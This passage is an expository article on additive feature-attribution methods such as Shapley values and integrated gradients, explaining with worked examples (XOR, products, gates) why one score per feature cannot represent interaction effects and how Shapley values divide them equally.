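# How additive per-feature attributions split and conceal interaction effects

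## Attributions and interactions: the definitions needed

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature of the input a number, called its attribution or score. For a loan application, the features might be income, age and level of debt. The score is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if the feature lowered it. In the best-known methods the scores are additive, meaning that they sum to the difference between the prediction and a reference output, so a reader can treat them as a breakdown of the prediction into parts.

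Some effects belong to no single feature. In a model that scores the sentiment of film reviews, "bad" lowers the score and "not" has little effect by itself, but "not bad" raises the score slightly. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gives negation as an example of a task that features acting independently cannot perform. An additive explanation has entries only for single words, so it has none for the effect of the pair. The definitions needed to trace what happens to that effect come mostly from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who produce something together might divide it.

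### Model, baseline and value function

A model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns one number. For a classifier, which chooses among several classes, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the raw score of one class, before the model turns its scores into probabilities. The model can be a neural network, a collection of decision trees or anything else with numerical inputs.

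An explanation also needs something to compare the prediction with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when people blame a cause, they consider, at least implicitly, what would have happened without it. They represent the absence of a cause with a baseline $x'$, a single reference input that supplies the values of absent features. They suggest a black image for an object recognition network, and for a text model a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. The model's output at the baseline, $f(x')$, is the reference output.

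With an input and a baseline in hand, one can ask what the model returns when only some of the features are present. Let $N$ be the set of all features and $S$ any subset of it. The value function is

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}),$$

which means: keep the input's values for the features in $S$, fill in the baseline's values for all the others, and run the model. So $v(\emptyset) = f(x')$ and $v(N) = f(x)$, and everything in between is the output on a hybrid of the two. Ten features give 1,024 such combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare this single-baseline value function with others that average absent features over a set of data, and find that the choice can change the scores a good deal.

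Game theorists call the features players, the subsets coalitions, and $v(S)$ the worth of coalition $S$. They usually require the empty coalition to be worth zero. Subtracting $f(x')$ from every value ensures this without changing the differences between values. The most important difference is the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a set $S$ that does not contain it, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This is the change in output when only feature $i$ switches from its baseline value to its input value.

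### Two ways of computing a score

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the features can switch one at a time from baseline to input. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With three features, $i$ comes first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and after exactly one of the other two in the remaining third.

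Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 to determine what a player can expect from taking part in a game, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it a central solution concept of cooperative game theory. Its standing rests on Shapley's proof that it is the only rule with four properties: the shares add up to the worth of the full coalition, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes a coalition's worth gets zero, and the shares in a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each.

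Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had already applied the idea to individual predictions, as Sarpong and Commey recount, when Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it popular under the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They observed that six existing explanation methods all amount to replacing the model, near one input, by a linear formula

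$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Among the six were LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around an input, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through a network's layers. Lundberg and Lee then carried the uniqueness theorem over: once one has settled what "absent" means, Shapley values are the only coefficients for this formula that meet three conditions they considered desirable. One is that the formula must reproduce the prediction exactly when all features are present. Another gives no credit to missing features. The last forbids a feature's score to fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

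Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues published in the same year, relies on slopes instead of switches:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The formula moves all features together along the straight line from baseline to input, averages the slope of $f$ with respect to feature $i$ along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that this takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, however many features there are. The Shapley formula instead runs the model on hybrids of input and baseline. The number of hybrids doubles with every added feature, so users with more than a couple of dozen features normally sample orders at random. Integrated gradients, however, requires a model with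 usable gradients, which Sundararajan and Najmi note rules out tree ensembles.

This method also has a precursor in economics, the same integral, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1974. Economists use it to divide the cost of a project among participants with different demands. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that certain desirable properties distinguish integrated gradients from rival methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers then found counterexamples, and it proves new results to replace the original claims.

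### Completeness

Both methods have the property that makes their scores additive. Write $a_i$ for the score of feature $i$ under either method. Completeness is the requirement that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

Game theorists call it efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy.

Adding the features one at a time, in any order, moves the output from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$, so their marginal contributions in that order sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Shapley values average these contributions over all orders, so they have the same sum. Integrated gradients also sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the slopes along a path and adding over all features gives the total change in $f$ between the path's endpoints. This requires $f$ to be continuous, and differentiable except at a negligible set of points. Networks made of the usual building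 blocks meet this condition, including those that use the ReLU, a unit that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not the individual scores. For a purely additive model, the individual scores are easy to determine. Take $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. Switching $x_1$ on adds 2 whether or not $x_2$ is on, and the slope with respect to $x_1$ is 2 everywhere, so both methods return 2 and 1. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) consider Shapley values attractive as measures of importance because of this case, where every player adds a fixed amount to any coalition and each score therefore has an obvious meaning. They study how far a given model departs from this case.

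### Interactions and dividends

With two features the departure is a single number. Let 1 stand for a feature's input value and 0 for its baseline value. The interaction is

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

The effect of switching on the first feature is $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$ when the second is on and $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$ when the second is off. The interaction is the first of these effects minus the second. If it is zero, the first feature has the same effect whether the second is on or off. The same is true of the second feature, because the expression is symmetric in the two. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) call an interaction positive when the combined effect of a pair of features is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when it is smaller.

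Pairs are not always enough. Gevaert and Saeys point out that two features may act additively in isolation and interact only once a third is present, and an effect of that sort belongs to the trio. The general definition goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1963 assigned every set of players a dividend, here $m(S)$: the part of $v(S)$ that no smaller subset of $S$ accounts for. One computes dividends from the bottom up. The empty set's dividend is $m(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset)$, the reference output. Each larger set then gets whatever remains of its value after subtracting the dividends of all its proper subsets:

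$$m(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} m(T).$$

Working through the subtractions gives a direct formula, an instance of the inclusion-exclusion principle, in which the signs alternate with the size of the subset:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(T).$$

For one feature, this is $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, the feature's main effect, which is its effect when no other feature is present. For two features, it is the interaction defined above. For three, it is the value of the trio, minus the values of the three pairs, plus the values of the three single features, minus the value of the empty set.

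In a small example game from Gevaert and Saeys, three players are worth 1, 2 and 4 alone. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 3, players 1 and 3 are worth 5, players 2 and 3 are worth 7, and all three are worth 8. Players 1 and 2 have a dividend of $3 - 1 - 2 = 0$ and players 1 and 3 have one of $5 - 1 - 4 = 0$, but players 2 and 3 have one of $7 - 2 - 4 = 1$. The trio's dividend is $8 - 3 - 5 - 7 + 1 + 2 + 4 - 0 = 0$. The game therefore consists of three main effects and one interaction, worth 1, between players 2 and 3. Someone who knew only that the trio is worth 8 and that its members' separate values sum to 7 could not tell which players produced the surplus.

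Dividends lose no information, because the dividends of all subsets of $S$, including the empty set, sum to $v(S)$. No other assignment of numbers to sets has this property. There are $2^d$ dividends, as many as there are values, but only $d$ scores. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) describe choosing a scoring rule as choosing how to summarise $2^d$ values in $d$ numbers. They insist on keeping this choice separate from the choice of value function, because no sharing rule can correct for a $v$ that measures the wrong thing.

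### A worked example

Consider the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$$

at the input $(1,1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$. Four runs of the model give the whole value function: $v(\emptyset) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = 2$, $v(\{2\}) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 7$. The main effects are therefore 2 and 1, and the interaction is $7 - 2 - 1 + 0 = 4$. The three dividends add up to the output, 7. Since the reference output is zero, 7 is also the total that any two scores must reach if they are to satisfy completeness.

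The dividends match the coefficients in the formula only because the input consists of ones and the baseline of zeros. At the input $(3,2)$ with the same baseline, the model returns 32, and the dividends are 6, 2 and 24. The interaction now makes up three quarters of the output, up from four sevenths, though the model has not changed. A dividend therefore depends on the input and baseline as well as the model.

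### XOR, product and gate

Joint effects come in many shapes. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, tested methods for detecting interactions on products, on the larger and the smaller of two features, and on curved functions of their sum. Three simple cases already behave quite differently from one another. Their outputs on binary inputs, with a threshold of 0.5 for the gate, are:

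| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | XOR | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

XOR (exclusive or) returns 1 when exactly one of its two features is on. On binary inputs its formula is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. At $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, each feature has a main effect of 1 and the interaction is $-2$, so the output is 0, the same as at the baseline. Janizek and colleagues study a neural network that represents this function, with an output that is large when exactly one feature is on and small otherwise.

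The product, $x_1x_2$, is the opposite case. Neither feature has an effect alone, so both main effects are zero, and at $(1,1)$ the entire output is an interaction of 1. On binary inputs this is the logical "and", which practitioners call a feature cross when they add it to a model by hand. Dhamdhere and colleagues treat such functions as pure interaction, because the output differs from zero only when every member of the set is present. Any value function can be built from them. If $z_i$ is 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one, then any $v$ is a weighted sum of products of the $z_i$, with one product for each set of features and the dividends as coefficients. The formula for XOR already has this form.

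The conditional gate follows the rule "use $x_1$ only if $x_2$ exceeds a threshold $t$":

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 & \text{if } x_2 > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A medical model might work this way if it used a blood marker only in patients over a certain age. The gate has the same column in the table as the product, and the same dividends at $(1,1)$. The two differ once the inputs can take other values. With a threshold of 1, a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(3,2)$, the gate returns 3 and the product returns 6. Raising $x_2$ from 2 to 4 doubles the product to 12 but leaves the gate at 3, because the gate's second feature determines only whether the first one counts, not how much.

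The gate also jumps at the threshold unless $x_1$ is zero. Its slope with respect to $x_2$ is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at it. The gate therefore fails the continuity condition that guarantees completeness for integrated gradients. A network of continuous units can only approximate the jump with a steep ramp, which meets the condition. Decision trees have real jumps at every split that affects their output.

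## Why one number per feature cannot represent an interaction

An additive explanation also predicts an output for every combination of present and absent features, by adding the scores of the present features to the reference output. Completeness guarantees that this prediction is right when all the features are present, but not when only some are. If any features interact, no choice of scores makes the prediction right for every combination.

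### The contradiction in XOR

XOR at the input $(1,1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$, is enough to prove this. Since $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 0$, scores $a_1$ and $a_2$ that matched every combination would have to satisfy

$$a_1 = 1, \qquad a_2 = 1, \qquad a_1 + a_2 = 0.$$

Together, the first two equations give a sum of 2, but the third gives a sum of 0. However this discrepancy is divided among the three equations, the absolute errors add up to at least 2.

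Relative to the reference output, an additive formula returns $a_1$ for the first feature alone, $a_2$ for the second alone and $a_1 + a_2$ for both. Its interaction is $(a_1 + a_2) - a_1 - a_2 = 0$ whatever the scores are and however they are computed, so it cannot represent a nonzero interaction between any two features.

Adjusting the constant term too, instead of fixing it at the reference output, gives the formula $b + a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ three adjustable numbers for four points, but it still cannot fit XOR. *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, a programming exercise that accompanies the deep learning textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, works out the least-squares solution, in which both slopes are zero and the constant is 1/2.

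The output averages 1/2 over the two settings of $x_2$ whether $x_1$ is on or off, so the best linear formula gives $x_1$ a slope of zero. The same is true of $x_2$. Switching $x_1$ on always changes the output by 1, but it raises the output when $x_2$ is off and lowers it when $x_2$ is on, so the two changes cancel in the average. The best linear formula is therefore the constant 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 at all four points and includes neither feature, even though the two features together completely determine the output.

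### Counting what the scores leave out

With two features, the scores fall short by a single number, the interaction. The shortfall grows quickly with more features. Once $v(\emptyset)$ is fixed, a value function on $d$ features has $2^d - 1$ free numbers, one for each non-empty set, while an explanation has $d$ scores. That leaves $2^d - 1 - d$ dimensions unaccounted for:

| Features | Free numbers in $v$ | Scores | Dimensions lost |
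|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 20 | 1,048,555 |

The last column is also the number of sets with two or more members, so one dimension is lost for every possible interaction. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) makes the same point with equations. To match $v$ on every subset, the scores must satisfy $2^d$ equations in $d$ unknowns, so in general they can only match it approximately.

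Shapley values are a linear function of $v$, so the loss can be measured exactly, and the value functions that share any given list of scores form a family with $2^d - 1 - d$ dimensions. A contrived scoring rule could encode several numbers in the digits of one, but no continuous rule can do this without loss, and nobody could interpret the resulting scores.

A user might instead compute several kinds of score and compare them. Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, works out how much this helps when the scores are semivalues. A semivalue is a weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions in which the weights depend only on the size of the set that the feature joins. Examples are the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, which gives every set the same weight. All semivalues together determine only each feature's total dividend at each set size. These totals contain $d^2 -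 d + 1$ independent numbers, a count that Fried credits to earlier game theorists. With three features this is 7, which is enough to recover every dividend. With four it is 13 out of the 15 needed, and with ten it is 91 out of 1,023.

Fried's example of an invisible game has four features. With $z_i$ marking whether feature $i$ is present, it is

$$v = (z_1 - z_4)(z_2 - z_3) = z_1z_2 - z_1z_3 - z_2z_4 + z_3z_4.$$

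Each feature belongs to one pair worth $+1$ and one pair worth $-1$, so every semivalue gives all four features a score of zero. Yet the model returns $1$ when only features 1 and 2 are present and $-1$ when only features 1 and 3 are present.

How much this matters depends on the game. Fried measured a visible share of 0.90 to 1.00 for the games on which economists built the Shapley value's reputation, such as the division of airport landing fees, but only 0.089 for a random game. A trained model need not resemble either kind of game, so the dimension count shows how much can be lost but not how much is lost in a particular case.

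### Two models with the same scores

The loss is easy to see in a pair of models that Kumar and colleagues compare:

$$f_1 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3, \qquad f_2 = x_1 + 2x_2x_3.$$

At the input $(1,1,1)$, with a baseline of zeros, both return 3, and in both the Shapley values are $(1,1,1)$. For $f_1$ this is obvious. In $f_2$, adding $x_2$ contributes 2 if $x_3$ is already present and 0 if it is not. Since $x_3$ comes before $x_2$ in half of all orders, the average is 1. The full value functions are:

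| Features present | $v(S)$ for $f_1$ | $v(S)$ for $f_2$ | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The scores reproduce $f_1$ in every row, but for $f_2$ they are off by 1 in four of the eight rows. Kumar and colleagues get the same values of $v$ for $f_2$ by averaging absent features over independent normal distributions with mean zero, so the example does not depend on using a single baseline.

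The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the output. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to $f_1$ and 2 to $f_2$, and setting it to zero lowers them by the same amounts. If $x_3$ is absent, $x_2$ still adds 1 to $f_1$ but has no effect on $f_2$. Someone who had only the scores could not tell which of the two models they had, and for $f_2$ would wrongly expect changes to $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be equally effective.

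Sivill and Flach (2023) use the same function in *Shapley Sets*. They accept that equal scores make sense as shares of the change in the prediction, but object that the scores do not reflect how the model behaves. They propose giving $x_2$ and $x_3$ a single joint score, which yields 1 for $x_1$ and 2 for the pair.

### Shapley values as a least-squares fit

If an exact match is impossible, one can still look for the closest match, and Shapley values are the closest match under a particular weighting. They are the numbers $\phi_i$ that minimise

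$$\sum_{\emptyset \ne S \ne N} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)},$$

subject to the condition that they sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. The expression in large brackets is the error of the additive formula on one combination of features. The weight $w$ depends only on how many features are present, and it favours combinations that are nearly empty or nearly full. With ten features, a set of one or of nine counts 70 times as much as a set of five.

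Lundberg and Lee used this result to build KernelSHAP, a practical method that runs the model on a sample of hybrids of input and background and estimates all the scores at once by weighted linear regression. The weights are infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to match the reference output and the prediction exactly. While preparing their paper, they discovered that econometrics already had an equivalent formulation, which Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, trace to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988.

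For three features, all six intermediate sets have the same weight, so one can check the fit to $f_2$ by hand. The scores $(1,1,1)$ are off by 1 on four of the six sets, so the squared errors sum to 4. Giving the whole joint effect to $x_2$, with scores $(1,2,0)$, raises the sum to 8. No scores that total 3 give a sum below 4.

Subtracting the fitted formula from $v$ leaves a residual that contains every interaction unchanged, because an additive formula has no dividends for sets of two or more features. In the example, the residual is $-1$ for $\{2\}$ and for $\{3\}$ and 0 for $\{2,3\}$, so the pair's dividend in the residual is $0 + 1 + 1 = 2$, the same as in the model. Completeness adds the value of the interaction to the scores of $x_2$ and $x_3$, so the residual also contains an offsetting main effect of $-1$ for each. Kumar and colleagues use a closely related residual as a warning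 sign for individual features.

Other weights give other fits. Tsai and colleagues note that giving all subsets equal weight, with no condition on the total, produces Banzhaf values. For XOR, this fit is the flat line at 1/2. LIME's weights were chosen by judgement, and Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME does not in general return Shapley values. No weighting removes the residual, because every fit has only $d$ slopes, one per feature.

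*PolySHAP* (2026) shrinks the residual by adding products of features to the regression. The richer polynomial has the same Shapley values as $v$. The added terms can describe interactions if we keep them, but reducing the polynomial to one number per feature gives the same scores as we would get without them.

Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values can settle every hypothesis about a class of models if and only if every model in the class is additive, meaning that it has no interactions. The practical check they derive from this is to train an additive model on the same data and see whether it matches the original's accuracy. It does on many tabular datasets, but in their bird classification experiment the gap in accuracy was large.

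A failed check is more informative than a passed one. The theorem concerns value functions that average over the absent features given the values of the present ones. When features are correlated, such a $v$ can contain interactions even if the model is a plain sum. The Shapley values may therefore have lost information even when the additive fit is perfect.

### How large the errors must be

Knowing that some error is unavoidable, one would like to know how much. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study neural networks that build each prediction as a sum of contributions from single features or from groups of features. Their lower bounds apply to any list of $d$ scores, whatever method produced it. They measure two kinds of error, with zeros as the baseline:

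- The insertion error of a set $S$ is the gap between the sum of its scores and the change in output when one adds $S$ to the baseline.
- The deletion error of $S$ is the gap between the sum of its scores and the drop in output when one removes $S$ from the full input.

The total error is the sum of the errors over all $2^d$ subsets. For a single product of $d$ features at an input of ones, this error differs greatly between insertion and deletion. Under insertion, the output stays at 0 until every feature is present. Scores of zero for every feature are therefore right for every subset except the full set, where they miss by 1, so the total error is at most 1. Under deletion, removing any nonempty set of features drops the output from 1 to 0, so the scores in every such set would have to sum to 1. That would require $a_1 = 1$, $a_2 = 1$ and $a_1 + a_2 = 1$. This is the same type of contradiction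 as in XOR, and it recurs across the subsets.

A sum of two products is also hard under insertion. You et al. divide the features into three equal blocks and add two products, one over the features in the first two blocks and one over the features in the last two. The smallest case is $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$. Feature 2 alone produces 0, so $a_2$ should be 0. Features 1 and 3 without feature 2 also produce 0, so $a_1 + a_3$ should be 0. All three together produce 2, so the scores should sum to 2, but the first two requirements make them sum to 0. The total insertion error is therefore at least 2 for any scores, and $(0,1,0)$ attains this minimum.

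Their theorems generalise this reasoning. Finding the scores with the least total error is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Any suitable weighting of the contradictory requirements therefore gives a lower bound on the error. They prove such bounds for the deletion error of one product and the insertion error of two products.

How fast the bounds grow is a separate matter, which their theorems do not settle. You and colleagues solved the linear programs numerically for 2 to 20 features, fitted exponential curves to the results, and stated exponential growth as two conjectures. For the single product one can confirm the growth directly. All features play the same role and the total error is a convex function of the scores, so equal scores do as well as any others. For an even number of features the best common score is $2/d$, and the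 least total deletion error works out to

$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1,$$

which is 251 for ten features and 184,755 for twenty. The fitted curve gives about 185,000 for twenty. For the sum of two products, the evidence they offer is the fit, which is also looser.

You et al. conclude that per-feature networks are fundamentally incapable of modelling high-dimensional data. The exponential growth in total error is weak support for this, because the number of subsets also grows exponentially. Each added feature doubles the number of subsets but multiplies the fitted total error by only about 1.94 for the product and 1.22 for the two products, so the average error per subset falls. For the product under deletion, it falls from about 0.25 with ten features to 0.18 with twenty.

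The average error can be low even when the scores fail on the input they are meant to explain, though. If every feature in a sum of two products with 18 features gets a score of zero, the total insertion error is only 128 over 262,144 subsets, because nearly all subsets lack a complete product and the output is zero. The errors fall on the few subsets that contain a complete product, including the input being explained.

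### Scores for groups

The errors disappear if we can give scores to groups of features. You et al. prove that for a polynomial whose terms involve $m$ different sets of features, $m$ groups are enough for zero insertion error and zero deletion error. A group's score counts under insertion once all its members are present, and under deletion as soon as one member is removed. The single product needs one group that contains all the features and has a score of 1. The function $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$ needs the groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, each with a score of 1.

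These groups are the sets with non-zero dividends, and their scores are those dividends, so the theorem does not reduce how many numbers are needed to represent the model. XOR needs three groups for its two features, with scores of 1, 1 and $-2$, and a model in which all $d$ features interact could need $2^d - 1$ groups. Groups help when a model has few interactions and one can find them. The theorem guarantees that suitable groups exist, but finding them is a separate problem, for which You and colleagues train a network that proposes up to 20 groups for each input.

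Whether groups may overlap also matters. Sivill and Flach sort features into non-overlapping groups so that features in different groups do not interact. This works well for $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. In $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, however, feature 2 interacts with both of the others, so all three end up in one group, and its score of 2 is correct but only repeats the prediction.

### What completeness promises

A defender of additive scores can reply that completeness only requires the scores to sum to the correct total, not to match the model's output on every subset of features. Shapley values and integrated gradients both meet this requirement.

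Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) make the distinction precise in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with a property they call Sensitivity-$n$. A method has this property if the scores of any $n$ features add up to the drop in output from removing those features together. Completeness is the case where $n$ is the total number of features. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records the drop, has the property for $n = 1$ by construction. They prove that the five methods they examined, including occlusion and integrated gradients, have it for every $n$ only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. They remark that one number per feature gives too few degrees of freedom to capture nonlinear behavior.

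They also measured how closely real networks come to this. For inputs from several image and text datasets, they removed random sets of features, varying the size of the set, and correlated the drop in output with the sum of the removed features' scores. For a very shallow network that classified film reviews, the correlation was at its maximum for almost every set size, which suggests that each word contributed independently of the others. In such a model, the scores can replace the full value function. In all their experiments, the correlation for occlusion fell steadily as the sets grew.

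The reply is therefore sound, but if the scores are only shares of a total, a user cannot add two of them to find what the two features do together, or use one to find what would happen without that feature. Completeness is also a weak condition on its own. For XOR, the scores $(0,0)$ and $(5,-5)$ both satisfy it.

Requiring completeness can even worsen the match on other subsets. For a single product of $d$ features, setting every score to zero gives a total insertion error of at most 1, but it violates completeness because the output is 1. If the scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, the additive formula's outputs for the incomplete subsets sum to $2^{d-1} - 1$, because each feature belongs to half of all subsets. The true outputs for those subsets are all zero, so with ten features the total insertion error is at least 511.

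## How Shapley values divide an interaction

Completeness does not determine how much of an interaction goes to each feature. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features that take part in it. A joint effect of three features adds a third of its value to each of their scores and nothing to any other score.

### From random orders to equal shares

To see why, take one feature $i$ and one of the orders over which the Shapley value averages, and let $P$ be the set of features that come before $i$. Because $v$ of any set is the sum of the dividends of all its subsets, the marginal contribution of $i$ is

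$$v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P) = \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq P \cup \{i\} \\ i \in S}} m(S).$$

Dividends of sets without $i$ appear in the values both before and after $i$ arrives, so they cancel. Only the dividends of the sets that $i$ completes remain. The whole dividend of a set $S$ therefore goes to the last member of $S$ to arrive.

In a random order, each member of $S$ is equally likely to be the last of them, wherever the other features fall. The probability is $1/|S|$, so averaging over all orders gives

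$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, credit this result to Harsanyi. It is old but easy to overlook. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, list three works since 2020 that independently rediscovered versions of it. Enouen and Liu find it much more intuitive than the usual definition of the Shapley value, so they advise newcomers to wait for it.

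For $f = 2x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zeros, the features can be added in two orders. If $x_1$ goes first, it adds 2, and $x_2$ then adds 5. If $x_2$ goes first, it adds 1, and $x_1$ then adds 6. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 4 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. The interaction of 4 is counted toward whichever feature comes second, so each average includes the feature's main effect plus half the interaction: $2 + 4/2 = 4$ and $1 + 4/2 = 3$.

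### Other models with scores of 4 and 3

The numbers 4 and 3 establish only that each main effect plus half the interaction comes to that total, and for every number $c$ the model

$$f_c = \left(4 - \tfrac{c}{2}\right)x_1 + \left(3 - \tfrac{c}{2}\right)x_2 + c\,x_1x_2$$

meets this requirement. Here are five members of the family, all of which return 7 at $(1,1)$:

| Model | Interaction | Effect of adding $x_1$ alone | Effect of adding $x_1$ after $x_2$ |
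|---|---|---|---|
| $6x_1 + 5x_2 - 4x_1x_2$ | $-4$ | 6 | 2 |
| $4x_1 + 3x_2$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $2x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| $x_1 + 6x_1x_2$ | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| $-x_2 + 8x_1x_2$ | 8 | 0 | 8 |

With two features, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of the last two columns, which is 4 in every row. The value is the same even though $x_1$ has no effect by itself in the last model and has most of its effect by itself in the first.

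### Dilution in large interactions

Equal division has an awkward consequence when many features interact. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider the product of $d$ statistically independent features, each with a mean of zero. They average the model's output over the absent features, so that

$$v(S) = \prod_{j \in S} x_j \prod_{j \notin S} \mathbb{E}[X_j].$$

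Every absent feature contributes a factor of zero, so $v(S)$ is zero unless all the features are present. Only the full set has a non-zero dividend, which equals $f(x)$. Each feature therefore receives an equal share, $f(x)/d$, whatever its own value. At the input $(10, 1, 0.1)$, the product is 1 and all three scores are 1/3, although the first value is a hundred times the third.

Kumar and colleagues extend the result to all multiplicative functions of independent, zero-mean data. Strictly, the factors, rather than the features, must have zero mean. A product of squares does not qualify, because the square of a varying feature has a positive mean.

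The scores also shrink as more features join the product. With ten features, all at 1, each scores 0.1, even though setting any one of them to zero lowers the output by 1. Suppose the model also adds 0.2 times an eleventh feature that is at 1. That feature scores 0.2 and ranks first by Shapley value, even though setting it to zero lowers the output by only 0.2.

An attribution method that gives up completeness can still conceal an interaction. The Banzhaf value gives each member of an interaction $S$ a share of $1/2^{|S|-1}$, the chance that all the other members are present if each is in or out with equal probability. For the product of ten features, each feature's score is about 0.002, compared with 0.1 under the Shapley value.

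### Insensitivity to the form of an interaction

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object to splitting an interaction equally, even between two features. Their example is essentially $f = (x_1)^{100}x_2$, with an input of $(2,2)$ and a baseline of zeros. The output is $2^{101}$. Neither feature produces anything alone, so the whole output is an interaction and Shapley values give each feature $2^{100}$. They find this unsophisticated and intuitively incorrect, given that we know the mechanism. Raising $x_1$ by 1 per cent multiplies the output by about 2.7, while the same increase in $x_2$ raises it by 1 per cent. Integrated gradients assign $100/101$ of the output to $x_1$.

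The exponent does not affect the split because the Shapley formula uses the model's output only at hybrids of input and baseline. Here the hybrids are the four corners of a square, and any function that returns $2^{101}$ at $(2,2)$ and zero at the other three corners has the same scores. Likewise, in the conditional gate with a threshold of 1, both features score 1.5 at $(3,2)$, although the second only switches the first on. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that Shapley values do not depend on how the model behaves near the input, contrary to popular belief.

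Equal shares are appropriate in these cases if the user wants to know what happens when a feature returns to its baseline, because returning either one removes the entire output. But the output responds differently to smaller changes in each feature, and a user who wants to know about those needs a method that also evaluates the model at values between the baseline and the input.

### The case for equal shares

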